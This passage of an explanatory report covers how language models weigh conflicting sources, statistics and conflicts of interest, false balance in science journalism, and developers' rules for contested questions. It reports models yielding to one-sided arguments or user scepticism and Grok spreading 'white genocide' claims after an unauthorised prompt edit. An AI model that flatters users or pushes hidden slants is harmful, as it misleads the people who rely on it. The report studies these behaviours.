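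Most of the models also chose an answer when they had no good reason to. With the sources removed, nothing in the tables favoured either fact, so "Can't be answered" was the right response. When the researchers offered it as a third option, the three OLMo-2 models gave it an average probability of 1% or less. The best of the 13, a Qwen2.5 model, gave it 59%. A model that picks between two tables without sources may also be too certain about an ongoing dispute.

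### Recognising a reliable source and relying on it

If a model's answer doesn't reflect a source's reliability, the model may have failed to detect it, or detected it but not used it. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) separated these possibilities by testing 13 models, including several commercial ones, on 500 fictional scenarios set in places such as warehouses and libraries.

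In one set of questions, two observers disagreed about a fact. One had been right in seven of eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. The researchers asked the model which observer had the better record and, in a separate conversation, which version of the fact the evidence supported. Then they swapped the records and asked again. A model that relied entirely on track record would switch sides every time, an effect of 100 points, and one that ignored it would never switch.

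They measured the effect of independence in a similar way, by changing whether the reports came from separate original records or from a single shared one. These are results from the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios:

| Model | Identifies the better record | Effect of exchanging records | Effect of independence, with record and quality also varied | Effect of independence, with only the origin varied |
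|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 0.7 | 42.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 18.3 | 35.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 | 27.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 70.2 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.4 | 20.0 |

All five models could nearly always identify the observer with the better record, but they differed widely in how often they used this in their answers. GPT-6 Sol changed its answer every time the better observer changed sides. GPT-5.4 identified the better observer just as reliably but almost always gave the same answer whichever side that observer was on, and Qwen3.8-27B never changed its answer.

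Zhang and colleagues count none of these choices as correct, but GPT-6 Sol's behaviour is easy to defend. If there are two possible answers, an observer who is right half the time is no better than chance, so the other observer's report should decide the answer.

When the researchers varied track records, the quality of the evidence and independence together, GPT-5.4 responded strongly to whether reports had separate origins, while GPT-6 Sol barely responded. GPT-6 Sol did respond to independence in a simpler comparison, where two speakers always delivered two messages and only the number of original records behind them changed. The effect there was 42.3 points. It probably nearly disappeared in the fuller design because GPT-6 Sol's choices there followed track records almost completely.

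Repetition had less effect than in Schuster's experiments. Repeating a report moved most of the models by 7 points or less, though Claude Opus 4.7 moved 17.3 points towards the repeated report and GPT-6 Sol moved 23.0 points away from it. Newer models may handle repetition better, or Zhang's scenarios may have made it more obvious that both messages came from the same record. Some models had other weaknesses. The order of the reports swayed Qwen3.5-27B by 43.7 points, in favour of the later one, while the observers' records swayed it by only 0.7 points.

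Prompting can change these habits without retraining. Zhang's team tested three Qwen models by restating the facts about each source just before the final question. In Qwen3.5-27B, this raised the effect of swapping the sources' track records from 1.0 to 25.6 points. Rearranging the same facts into a ledger added nothing, but following the ledger with a general rule for weighing evidence raised the effect to 64.4 points. The same instructions may do little for other models. Qwen3.5-9B, a smaller model, still ignored track records after the same treatment, although it became more sensitive to whether sources were independent.

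Nearly all the capable models answered correctly once a trusted record settled the disputed fact. They differed when the evidence conflicted and nobody could check the fact, as is usual in a scientific controversy.

### Why independence matters most

Independence is the most useful of the features in these experiments for judging an apparent consensus. Suppose a chatbot retrieves twelve pages about a food additive. Ten call it safe and two report harm. The ten include a government factsheet, an encyclopedia article and several newspaper stories, all from publishers with good records, but all ten rely on the same review. The other two describe separate trials by unconnected teams. Counting pages gives ten to two in favour of safety, and weighting them by reputation would probably increase the margin, but the pages have only three independent origins, and two of those report harm.

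The chatbot would still have to judge the quality of the review and the trials, and a good review of thirty studies could outweigh both trials. But it would then be comparing three pieces of evidence instead of twelve. Judging each page separately, however carefully, would not reveal this, because it depends on how the pages relate to one another.

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) applies the same idea to news. It treats a claim as well supported when the reports of it are independent, rather than when the outlets are reputable. The paper compares this to the newsroom rule that a story needs two independent sources, however many publications carry it. Telling copies from independent reports automatically is difficult. Software often compares texts by converting them into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, but this method rated independent reports of an event as nearly as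 similar to the original story as rewrites were, since they all describe the same event. The paper instead links rewrites by the names and quotations they share.

Studies are harder to sort by independence than news reports because they are often only partly independent. Two trials may share some patients, an author or a sponsor. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) tests part of this problem by giving models reports from the same source at four levels of dependence and comparing their answers with exactly calculated probabilities. In Zhang's scenarios, by contrast, reports either shared an original record or did not. A model could judge every one of those scenarios correctly and still count ten sponsored studies as independent because each has its own data.

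### Impossible statistics

A model could rely less on its sources' identity if it could judge their evidence directly. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) tested this with six models in a series of simulated workplace conversations. In one, four sources disagreed about what share of a company's customers stayed. In the others, the dispute was about the return on an advertising campaign or the prevalence of a disease. One source, an analyst, supported an estimate with varying kinds of method and statistics. The model then gave its own estimate.

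Pradhan and Goley scored how far the model moved towards the analyst:

influence = (model's estimate − average of the others) / (analyst's estimate − average of the others)

If the analyst says that 75% of customers stayed and the other three sources average 46%, a model scores 0 for answering 46%, 0.5 for answering 60.5%, and 1 for answering 75%.

Some of the analyst's statistics were impossible. For example, the analyst might report a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03% from a sample of 2,400 accounts. The interval is meant to show sampling uncertainty, and with 2,400 accounts it should run from about 73% to 77%.

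When the models reviewed this claim by itself, all six identified the flaw at least 95% of the time. In the conversation, they gave the analyst about as much influence as when the statistics were valid. Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, scored 0.67 with impossible statistics and 0.68 with valid ones, averaged over the three topics. Overall, impossible statistics added about 74% as much influence as valid ones. Some models noticed the problem but still relied on the figure. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that "something seems off" about the interval, then gave the analyst's figure significant weight.

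The averages combine topics that differed in important ways. The models rarely spotted the flaw in the advertising statistics even in isolation, so they could hardly have used it in a conversation. In the customer example, where the flaw was most obvious, the stronger models did discount the statistics. Pradhan and Goley also calculated the analyst's share of the four sources' total influence on the estimate. For Opus 4.5, this was 60% when the analyst described a sound method without statistics, 72% with valid statistics and 60% again with impossible ones. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 showed the same pattern. On this measure, the impossible statistics added almost nothing to the analyst's influence, although a reader might reasonably trust someone who reports an impossible figure less than someone who reports none.

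The disease example supports Pradhan and Goley's argument better. In it, the analyst claimed a correlation of 0.97 between two measures that are too unreliable to agree so closely. Opus 4.5 identified the flaw in 96% of isolated reviews. But in the conversation, the analyst's share of influence rose from 75% with a realistic correlation of 0.71 to 84% with the impossible one, because the higher number was more impressive.

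The models were much better at rejecting an unsuitable method. When the analyst used technical language from an unrelated kind of analysis, most models gave the estimate little more weight than an unsupported assertion. This is some protection against jargon, but interested parties seldom need to rely on it. The sponsored trials described earlier often used sound methods to study questions that suited the sponsor.

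The researchers also trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of two of the models, Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1. When a claim appeared alone, a classifier trained on one topic could usually separate valid from impossible statistics on another. In the conversation, its performance fell almost to chance, while a similar classifier that separated suitable from unsuitable methods still worked well. The information about validity had apparently become too weak to detect, or had taken a form that these classifiers could not detect.

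Warnings did not reliably solve the problem. Pradhan and Goley tried telling the models to think critically, which had little effect. They also tried an instruction to check that each source's statistics were consistent, and a checklist that named the very kinds of error they had planted. The table gives the change in the analyst's influence:

| Model | Instruction: impossible statistics | Instruction: valid statistics | Checklist: impossible statistics | Checklist: valid statistics |
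|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.24 | −0.05 | −0.39 | −0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.15 | −0.17 | −0.45 | −0.30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.04 | −0.03 | −0.01 | +0.12 |
| Qwen3 32B | −0.04 | −0.04 | +0.12 | +0.24 |
| OLMo 3.1 | −0.19 | −0.16 | +0.05 | +0.10 |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.19 | −0.15 | −0.22 | −0.04 |

A useful warning would lower trust in the impossible statistics but not in the valid ones. Where trust fell, it usually fell for both. With the simple instruction, Sonnet 4.5's trust fell slightly more for the valid statistics than for the impossible ones. Pradhan and Goley conclude that warnings produce blanket scepticism. That fits most of the table, but it overstates the problem for Opus 4.5 with the instruction and GPT-5.4 with the checklist, which both discounted the impossible statistics about five times as much as the valid ones.

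Distrusting all studies would be harmful in a real controversy. Tobacco companies spent decades encouraging the public to doubt good evidence, and a chatbot that responded to every warning by giving all studies less weight would have a similar effect.

### Disclosed conflicts of interest

Pradhan and Goley also varied whether the sources had a conflict of interest, although they report the result only in an appendix. The analyst and two of the other sources sometimes came with an extra sentence about their connection to the matter. In the customer example, the analyst might add "Same model I built when I sourced them", which implies the analyst had brought the company to the firm as an investment.

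These disclosures changed the analyst's influence by 0.018 on average, and by between −0.006 and 0.027 in individual models. Replacing a bare claim with a well-described method and statistics changed it by 0.445, about 25 times as much. The effect of disclosure was larger, at 0.056, when the analyst disagreed with all the other sources.

The test was too weak to show that models ignore conflicts of interest. The disclosures were hints, and some made sense only to a reader who knew how investment firms work. Others were not conflicts at all. In the disease example, the analyst sometimes disclosed that the same model had predicted an earlier outbreak before the state's own monitoring detected it, which is a good reason to trust the analyst more. The average also appears to combine disclosures by the analyst with disclosures by rival sources. If models discounted everyone with a conflict, those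 effects would partly cancel.

A better test would state plainly that a product's maker had paid for a study. *Under the Influence* (2026) cites research by Critchley and Nicol in which people found scientific research less credible after learning that it was privately funded. A model might overreact to the same information and treat a sponsor's name as evidence of harm, contrary to the food dye calculation.

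### Real findings and one-sided arguments

Some experiments have used real scientific results. For *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) assembled 96,000 hypotheses from published biological data. A typical one was that a certain drug reduces a certain gene's activity in one type of cancer cell. The researchers gave a model up to 16 results from related experiments and asked it to estimate the probability that another experiment, whose result they withheld, supported the hypothesis.

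Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol were fairly good at ranking hypotheses. Given one that was supported and one that was not, they gave the supported one the higher probability about three-quarters of the time. The probabilities themselves were much less useful. Half of the hypotheses were true, and the models' forecasts, which tended to be too low, scored no better than a forecast of 50% every time.

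Igoe and colleagues also revealed the results one at a time to measure how much each one changed a model's estimate. Every model changed its estimate more than the evidence justified. An untrained version of the open model Qwen3 did worst, with changes about eight times too large. Opus 5 also gave more weight to broad summaries of the genome than to specific measurements that biologists considered more relevant.

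Additional training corrected much of this. The researchers rewarded Qwen3 for accurate probabilities, and one version of the resulting model, Ibis0, made changes close to the right size. Most of the team work at Edison Scientific, which developed Ibis0, so they had an interest in its success, but they have released the data, code and model for others to check. The model's skill at ranking hypotheses did not transfer well to kinds of biology it had not trained on. Igoe and colleagues suggest that the same method could measure how models respond to conflicts of interest, but have not yet tried this.

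Models are at particular risk of overreacting to evidence when someone else has chosen it. Cisneros-Velarde (2026), in *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?*, asked five open models about 30 contentious historical, political and religious topics, first without any arguments and then after listing several for one side. Each argument was a single plain sentence, and he checked that none contained false information. The largest model, gpt-oss-120b, answered yes to 13% of the questions at first and to 60% after reading the arguments as a block of text. Llama 3.3 70B went from 10% to 43%. When he instead stated the view and asked the models to confirm it with a yes or no, nearly all the answers stayed neutral.

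Changing an answer after reading good arguments is not necessarily a mistake, and the models were not just agreeing with whatever they read, since fewer answers favoured the suggested view when Cisneros-Velarde replaced the arguments with ones about other topics. But someone may have selected the arguments to favour one side, as the propagandist selected results in Weatherall and colleagues' simulations. A careful reader who saw only arguments for one side would wonder what the other side had to say. The experiment doesn't show whether the models allowed for such selection, but if they did, they often changed their answers anyway.

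### From invented facts to real papers

Most of these experiments used invented facts or workplace messages, because a model's existing knowledge would otherwise have affected its choices. But a model that answers a question about glyphosate or repressed memory has already learned from thousands of texts on the subject, and it has to weigh new documents against them. None of the experiments tested whether a model discounts the right parts of a real literature shaped by companies or campaigners.

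The invented cases are also unusually clear. Zhang's scenarios gave each observer's exact record and let the model trace every report to its origin. Real texts often omit this information. The 1992 *New York Times* article on recovered memory didn't mention that its experts shared an affiliation, so even a model that weighed independence perfectly would have counted them separately.

Software can recover some of the missing information from published papers. DeBono, Amar and colleagues (2025), in *A large language model-based tool for identifying relationships to industry in research*, tested InfluenceMapper, which uses a version of GPT-4o-mini trained on 7,861 labelled biomedical papers. The tool reads a paper's funding statement, acknowledgments and declarations of interest, lists the organisations named there, and classifies each one's relationship to the study and its authors. The categories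 include funding the study, supplying data, employing an author and paying for expert testimony.

The team applied the tool to 2,046 studies that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had reviewed in assessing benzene, cobalt and the sweetener aspartame. After people checked the results, the team found 770 relationships with 320 industry organisations. Depending on the substance, 4% to 8% of the studies disclosed industry funding, and 7% to 14% disclosed some connection with industry. The tool was almost always right when it reported that a company had funded a study, but it was less reliable about individual authors and often wrongly reported that an author had received research money directly.

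People still had to decide which organisations belonged to industry, because the tool could not reliably distinguish industry bodies with names like "Benzene Health Research Consortium" from academic ones. A university address did not prove independence either. Several of the benzene studies had authors at the University of California, Berkeley, who disclosed that they had testified for defendants in lawsuits over benzene exposure.

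InfluenceMapper finds only what a paper discloses, and DeBono and colleagues did not measure how many disclosed connections it missed. In 52 studies, at least one author worked for an industry organisation but the paper declared no relationship between any author and an outside body. The tool could have found Monsanto's name in the acknowledgments of the glyphosate review, but not the claim that Monsanto had drafted the review. The 1967 Harvard review did not mention the sugar trade, and most of the passive-smoking reviews did not mention their sponsors, so the tool would have found neither.

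## When does balance become false balance?

A chatbot with information on who paid for every study would still have to decide how much room to give each side. Journalists faced this problem long before chatbots did. A reporter on deadline who can't judge a scientific claim can find someone who disputes it, quote both people and let the reader decide. This works well enough when the evidence is close to even, but when one side has much stronger evidence, readers may wrongly conclude that the two are evenly matched.

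### Two sides in the news

In *Balance as bias*, Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) measured how common false balance was in newspaper coverage of climate change. They read a sample of 636 from 3,543 news stories on global warming published in four leading US newspapers between 1988 and 2002. Of the 340 that dealt with whether humans were contributing to the warming, just under 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that they were and the view that natural variation explained all of it. Another 35% reported both views but stressed the human contribution, which Boykoff and Boykoff thought came closest to the science. About 6% reported only the human contribution, and about 6% mainly cast doubt on it.

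In 1988 and 1989 most stories stressed the human causes of climate change. Two-sided stories became dominant in 1990, as the subject grew more political and a small group of sceptics became regular sources. Some companies saw that this coverage helped them. In 1998 someone leaked a draft plan in which oil companies, trade associations and conservative policy groups proposed to recruit and train sympathetic scientists. They would judge its success partly by the percentage of news articles that raised questions about climate science.

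Boykoff and Boykoff compared every year's coverage with much the same scientific consensus, but scientists became more certain over the period. In 1990 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses the research, said that scientists probably wouldn't clearly detect human influence on the climate for at least a decade. By 2001 it thought that greenhouse gases had likely caused most of the warming of the previous 50 years. A story that presented two sides on the cause of warming was therefore easier to defend in 1990 than in 2002.

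*Balance as Bias* (2004) reported that 78% of the stories about what to do about global warming gave balanced coverage to cautious and urgent action, and it counted this as bias. In *Boykoff Revisited* (2008), a post on the blog Inkstain, the journalist John Fleck agreed that false balance was a problem but objected that the paper had confused scientific findings with decisions about how to respond to them. He was right. Physics can show that emissions warm the planet, but whether to tax them also depends on costs and values, so newspapers should report several views on the tax.

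### What readers make of two experts

In *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, Koehler (2016) tested what 393 US residents believed after reading about expert opinion, which counting articles can't show. Each read one of four statements about economics, along with the percentages of a real panel of economists who agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. The economists were split on two of the statements and nearly all agreed with the other two. For instance, 93% agreed and 2% disagreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than rules on cars' fuel economy.

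Some participants saw only the percentages, and others also saw a short comment from one economist on each side. The comments added no information about how many economists agreed, because the percentages already covered the whole panel. Yet people who read them thought the panel agreed less about the two near-unanimous statements, and were less inclined to think there was enough agreement to guide government policy. The comments made little difference for the statements that did divide the economists. Showing the percentages before rather than after the comments made no clear difference to perceived agreement.

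Koehler ran three similar studies on films, in which people estimated a film's overall score from the number of good, mixed and bad reviews. Adding excerpts from the best and worst reviews lowered the average estimate for well-reviewed films from 90.0 to 88.4 in one study, and from 88.9 to 84.0 in another where participants had to rate each excerpt. Both changes are small, but the participants who rated excerpts also thought that critics disagreed much more in general.

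One of Koehler's possible explanations is that people don't allow for how the comments were chosen. They know that the dissenter belongs to a tiny minority, but they still see dissent take up half the space. Koehler deliberately chose subjects on which few people have strong feelings, so the effect could be larger or smaller for vaccines or climate change.

### Reporting the weight of evidence

In 2005, the communication scholar Sharon Dunwoody proposed a remedy called *weight-of-evidence reporting*. Reporters still describe the competing views, but they also find out where most of the evidence and expert opinion lies and tell the audience. For example, a story about vaccines and autism could quote a doctor who believes in a link, as long as it also made clear that large studies have found none and that very few specialists agree.

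Koehler's results show that even exact figures don't fully cancel the effect of two opposing comments. Because every participant received the figures, the results don't show that they are useless. Koehler also summarises earlier experiments in which information about the weight of evidence reduced the effect of two-sided stories, although vague wording did not remove it. In one of these experiments, figures on expert agreement did more to protect people's beliefs about vaccines when a photograph of scientists accompanied them. This is a little worrying, because a photograph isn't evidence and anyone can add one.

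Imundo and Rapp (2021) tested weight-of-evidence reporting on climate change in three experiments. Reading a contrarian view lowered people's estimates of expert agreement, even when the consensus view was presented with it and whether or not the contrarian was an expert. According to Northwestern University's *The Dangers of Balanced Climate Change Reporting*, participants gave the contrarians less weight if they then read a statement stressing the consensus. So weight-of-evidence reporting helps, but the choice of whom to quote can still mislead readers.

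The BBC tried to apply a similar principle to all its science coverage. In the BBC Trust's *Review of impartiality and accuracy of the BBC's coverage of science* (2011), the geneticist Steve Jones praised most of the output but criticized an "over-rigid" approach to impartiality. He imagined a mathematician who discovers that 2 + 2 = 4, an activist who insists on 5, and a presenter who concludes that the answer is something like 4.5. He also cited the scare over the MMR (measles, mumps and rubella) vaccine. A survey at the height of the scare found that most people thought the evidence must be equally strong on both sides because the media had given them equal time.

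The Trust wanted programmes to give views "due weight", but said this did not mean excluding critics. In one of Jones's examples, a radio programme interviewed a scientist about genetically modified potatoes, then let a campaigner make a series of inaccurate claims with no scientist there to reply. Jones pointed out that some scientists do worry about genes crossing between species, and that the programme could have invited one of them.

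The same review found signs that BBC journalists trusted scientists too much. Researchers at Imperial College London reported that contributors expressed caution about scientific claims in only a minority of the coverage. Three-quarters of the broadcast news items about research covered work for which the institution had issued a press release. Evidently, a broadcaster can give cranks too much time while also relying too heavily on what universities tell it.

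The BBC appointed a science editor and began training its editors (Carbon Brief, *A quick audit of due weight in the BBC’s coverage*). But in 2014 Jones said the BBC was still making the same mistakes (Ponsford, 2014, *BBC News sticking two fingers up to management*).

### A question closed too early

Giving each view due weight requires knowing what experts think, and an interested party can misrepresent expert opinion too. On 19 February 2020, seven weeks after China reported the outbreak that became the Covid-19 pandemic, 27 scientists published a letter in *The Lancet* supporting their Chinese colleagues. They condemned "conspiracy theories suggesting that COVID-19 does not have a natural origin", said that scientists overwhelmingly believed the virus came from wildlife, and declared no competing interests.

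The zoologist Peter Daszak organised the letter, which appeared to readers to come from 27 scientists with nothing at stake. He ran EcoHealth Alliance, a research charity that had funded and worked with the Wuhan Institute of Virology for years. Times Higher Education's *Under-fire Lancet admits conflict of interest on lab-leak letter* (2021) notes that critics thought this could make him partly responsible if the virus had leaked from that laboratory. Emails released by the campaign group U.S. Right to Know (2021) include a draft sent from an EcoHealth address on 6 February. The group's *Scientist with conflict of interest leading Lancet COVID-19 Commission task force* reports that Daszak wrote the letter and that four other signatories held positions at EcoHealth.

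The letter also blurred three possibilities: that someone engineered the virus, that a natural virus escaped from a laboratory, and that people caught it from animals elsewhere. The signatories cited studies of the virus's genome, which were good evidence of its relationship to bat viruses but could not show whether the first patient caught it at a market or in a laboratory. A reader who wondered about a laboratory accident could easily conclude that scientists had ruled it out.

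In June 2021 *The Lancet* published an addendum acknowledging that readers had questioned the declaration, particularly as it applied to Daszak. "There may be differences in opinion as to what constitutes a competing interest," the journal wrote. The journal had invited all 27 authors to reconsider their statements, and Daszak expanded his. Fox News reported that he said his pay was a salary from EcoHealth and that neither he nor the charity had taken money from China. He also stepped aside from the journal's inquiry into the pandemic's origin.

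The signatories had a reasonable case. Rumours of a bioweapon were circulating, Chinese scientists were under attack while trying to share data, and earlier coronavirus outbreaks had come from animals. One signatory, Stanley Perlman, later said the letter was aimed at claims that the virus was engineered, which most scientists still reject. The signatories may well have been right about the virus's origin too. Critics say the letter stifled debate, but nobody has measured its effect. President Trump's support for the laboratory theory that spring probably also made many scientists and reporters wary of it.

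But the signatories could have defended their colleagues without calling an open question a conspiracy theory. In *Investigate the origins of COVID-19*, Bloom, Chan and colleagues wrote in May 2021 that a laboratory accident and natural spread both remained viable explanations, and called for an investigation. Michael Worobey, one of these 18 scientists, led a 2022 study that found evidence for natural spread: the earliest known cases clustered around a Wuhan market that sold live wild animals.

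The available evidence still favours spread from animals but does not settle the matter. Researchers have found genetic traces of the virus and of susceptible animals in the same market samples, but no infected animal from the market. Nor has anyone shown that a laboratory held the virus before the outbreak. *Virology under the Microscope*, a 2023 statement by virologists, describes both origins as plausible and the animal one as better supported. *Can Science Help Resolve the Controversy* (Casadevall, Weiss and Imperiale, 2021) took a similar view and warned that science could offer only probabilities. *A Critical Analysis of the Evidence for the SARS-CoV-2 Origin Hypotheses* (Alwine, Casadevall and colleagues, 2023) blamed the continuing debate mainly on missing data. Casadevall and Imperiale worked on both of the last two papers, so these are not independent assessments. Virologists also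 have an interest in the question, since a laboratory origin would probably bring stricter rules for their research.

Official bodies have not settled the origin of COVID-19. In January 2025 the US Central Intelligence Agency judged a laboratory origin more likely, but with low confidence. That June an advisory group to the World Health Organization said that the available evidence suggested an animal origin, but that it could not exclude a laboratory accident because China had not supplied the information it had requested.

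Daszak's undeclared interest is a reason to give his letter less weight, but, as with the food dye, it isn't evidence for the opposite conclusion. It doesn't justify certainty about a laboratory leak, just as the letter didn't justify certainty about a natural origin.

### Four tests of a live dispute

Reporters who gave climate sceptics half the space treated a largely settled question as open, while the Lancet signatories treated an open question as settled. Four questions help to tell a live dispute from a manufactured one:

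1. **Do qualified people disagree?** A petition signed by thousands of people from other fields doesn't count for much.
2. **Do they still disagree after seeing the same evidence?** If one side is hiding data, the disagreement may last only as long as the secret.
3. **Does each side have independent data?** Ten papers that reinterpret one sponsored study add little to it.
4. **Do they dispute the main claim or only its size?** Climate scientists can argue about how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide causes without doubting that it causes some.

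An interested party can get around any one of these. It can fund sincere, qualified dissenters, as the cigarette makers did with the geneticist Clarence Little, and it can pay for new data. It is much harder to keep well-informed people with no stake in the matter disagreeing once everyone has seen all the evidence.

The table applies the tests to one claim from each of the report's main cases.

| Test | Smoking causes lung cancer (1964) | Sugar does particular harm beyond its calories (now) | Repression explains why people forget abuse (now) |
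|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified people disagree | Few, and the industry supported some of them | Yes | Yes, though even Brewin does not defend unconscious repression |
| They disagree after seeing the same evidence | Hardly; company staff who reviewed it privately accepted much of it | Largely, since most of the studies are public | Partly; they share the published studies, but clinicians also rely on their own patients |
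| Each side has independent data | No; the doubters mostly pointed to other causes | To some extent, but food-industry ties are more common on one side | Little that tests repression directly |
| The dispute is about the main claim | Yes, in public | No; it is about how much harm sugar does and how | Yes, about the mechanism; few deny that some people forget abuse and later recall it |
| Result | Manufactured | Live but narrow | Live, with weak evidence for repression |

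The answers to the four questions depend on the date and the exact claim. In 1967 the whole question of sugar and heart disease was still open, even though the sugar industry was secretly funding one side. An interested party can join a real dispute as well as invent one, so evidence of its involvement doesn't answer any of the four questions. In the memory dispute, "false memory syndrome" would do much worse on these questions than the claim that suggestion can create false memories.

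A scientific dispute can be unresolved even when one side has stronger evidence. Qualified people still disagree about the origin of Covid-19, and some of the evidence is missing. But scientists who favour an animal origin can point to case locations and market samples, while the argument for a laboratory accident relies mostly on circumstantial evidence, such as the location of the Wuhan Institute of Virology and its research on similar viruses. Presenting the two explanations as equally well supported would therefore be false balance, though it would also be wrong to call the question settled.

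### When a user doubts the science

Chatbot users can argue back in a way that newspaper readers mostly can't, so a model that tends to agree with users might say "both sides have a point" as soon as they sound sceptical. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, 2026) tested for this in three small open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B). It collected 135,000 responses to questions about climate change, vaccine safety and evolution, with the user sounding neutral, concerned, mildly sceptical or strongly sceptical.

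None of the models gave falsely balanced answers on climate change. Cheon measured how often they used language that asserts the consensus. Llama's score rose from 0.066 with a neutral user to 0.185 with a strongly sceptical one. Qwen's rose less, and Mistral's hardly changed. A separate judge compared pairs of Llama's answers and rated the one to the sceptical user more assertive in 64% of cases.

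When the user was strongly sceptical, Llama's score on questions that required correcting a myth rose by 0.133 for climate change but fell by 0.050 for vaccines. The drop is small, the measure is based on word choice, and Qwen did not show the same weakness. Still, a good result on climate change doesn't guarantee a good one on vaccines.

Over five turns of growing scepticism about climate change, Llama became less assertive about basic facts and more assertive in correcting myths, so its average assertiveness barely changed. Cheon tested this with only a modest number of questions, so the exact sizes of these changes are uncertain.

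Mistral may have kept to its answer because it barely detected the user's doubt, rather than because it was confident in the science. Cheon trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity to tell strongly sceptical users from neutral ones. The classifiers were right every time with Llama and Qwen but only 72% of the time with Mistral. When the pressure continued over five turns, Mistral did start to react.

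These results don't show how models handle unsettled questions, and larger models may behave differently even on settled ones. Cheon chose topics with a strong consensus, so asserting the consensus more firmly was always an improvement. On a live dispute, the same firmness could be a fault. Llama became more assertive when users expressed doubt, even without new evidence. If it did that when someone questioned repression or the origin of Covid-19, it would be expressing more certainty than the evidence allows. A model that had learned the Lancet letter's position in 2020 and held to it whenever users suggested a laboratory accident would have seemed robust, even though the question was unsettled.

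## What do AI developers tell their models to do, and what interests do they have?

AI developers influence how firmly their models state a scientific consensus. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which make ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, publish some of their rules for how their models should handle contested questions. These companies also have money at stake in several disputes about AI.

### The developers' written rules

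OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) is a public set of instructions to its models. It separates factual questions from moral ones. On factual questions, models should emphasise "positions with the strongest scientific support". On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, they should usually give context without taking a stance. Where there are several significant views, they should give each attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support".

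This resembles the "due weight" that the BBC Trust asked for, but OpenAI doesn't explain whether acceptance or evidence should count for more when they conflict. For example, most therapists and most of the public accept repression, although the evidence for it is weak. OpenAI also tells models to use reliable sources without explaining how to recognise them. The glyphosate review would have looked reliable for most of the 25 years before its retraction.

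According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update to the document clarified how models should handle "false or unsupported premises". That could help with a question like "How do doctors treat false memory syndrome?", which assumes that medicine recognises the condition.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) has a similar purpose, and the company calls it the "final authority" on its vision for Claude. Anthropic wants Claude to hold back its opinions mainly where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, it wants Claude to say so plainly and avoid false balance. Anthropic also accepts that seeking the truth may sometimes mean disagreeing with experts.

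In its public guidelines for the Gemini app, Google tells Gemini not to give harmful medical information that conflicts with scientific or medical consensus, and to offer several viewpoints on political subjects by default. The medical rule is sensible for a product with so many users, because the consensus is usually right and mistakes can injure people. But a chatbot following it in 1980 would have told people that excess acid caused their ulcers, when most ulcers were caused by a bacterial infection.

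xAI publishes some of the standing instructions that it gives Grok before a conversation starts. It began doing so in May 2025, after someone at the company changed them without approval and Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. One version told Grok not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media". Another told it to look for sources representing all sides and to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased.

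| Developer | Separates facts from values? | Expert consensus | Who produced the consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Counts alongside evidence | No rule |
| Anthropic | Yes, but it advises similar restraint where evidence is ambiguous | Evidence comes first, and Claude may disagree with experts | No specific rule |
| Google | Partly | Strong deference on medical questions | No rule |
| xAI | Partly | Grok should not defer blindly | Grok should expect bias in the media; no rule about research |

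None of the four developers tells its model to find out who paid for the research behind a consensus or whether the studies are independent. A model might do this anyway, since all four want accurate answers. xAI comes closest with its warning about the media, but that warning would not have helped Grok detect a ghostwritten journal article. It could also lead Grok to discount good reporting along with bad. Pradhan and Goley found this kind of blanket scepticism when they warned models about faulty statistics.

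Models don't always follow these rules. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec, and *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes tests that OpenAI built to measure how well they do. Businesses that build chatbots on OpenAI's models can also override the rule on objectivity. In one of OpenAI's examples, a business tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the model should comply even though the user may not know about the instruction. A pesticide company could presumably ask for a similar slant on pesticides, although OpenAI's usage policies forbid some kinds of deception.

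### The US government's rules

Governments can also influence what models say, especially if they are large customers. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which covers the language models that federal agencies buy. It has two principles:

- **Truth-seeking:** models should answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
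- **Ideological neutrality:** developers should not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgements or can easily see them.

The White House budget office issued guidance in December 2025 that gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Agencies must put the principles into contracts and obtain basic documentation about each model. They can also ask for more detail, including a model's standing instructions and the results of bias tests. Also in December, Trump signed an order that could extend the idea beyond government purchases. It directed the Federal Trade Commission to explain when federal law on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs".

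There is a reasonable case for rules like these. A government that uses a chatbot to inform citizens or draft reports should want the chatbot to be accurate, and can demand documents that an ordinary user can't. The order's complaint also has some basis, because in 2024 Google's image generator showed popes and America's founders as the wrong race or sex. The principle on uncertainty would suit most of the disputes in this report.

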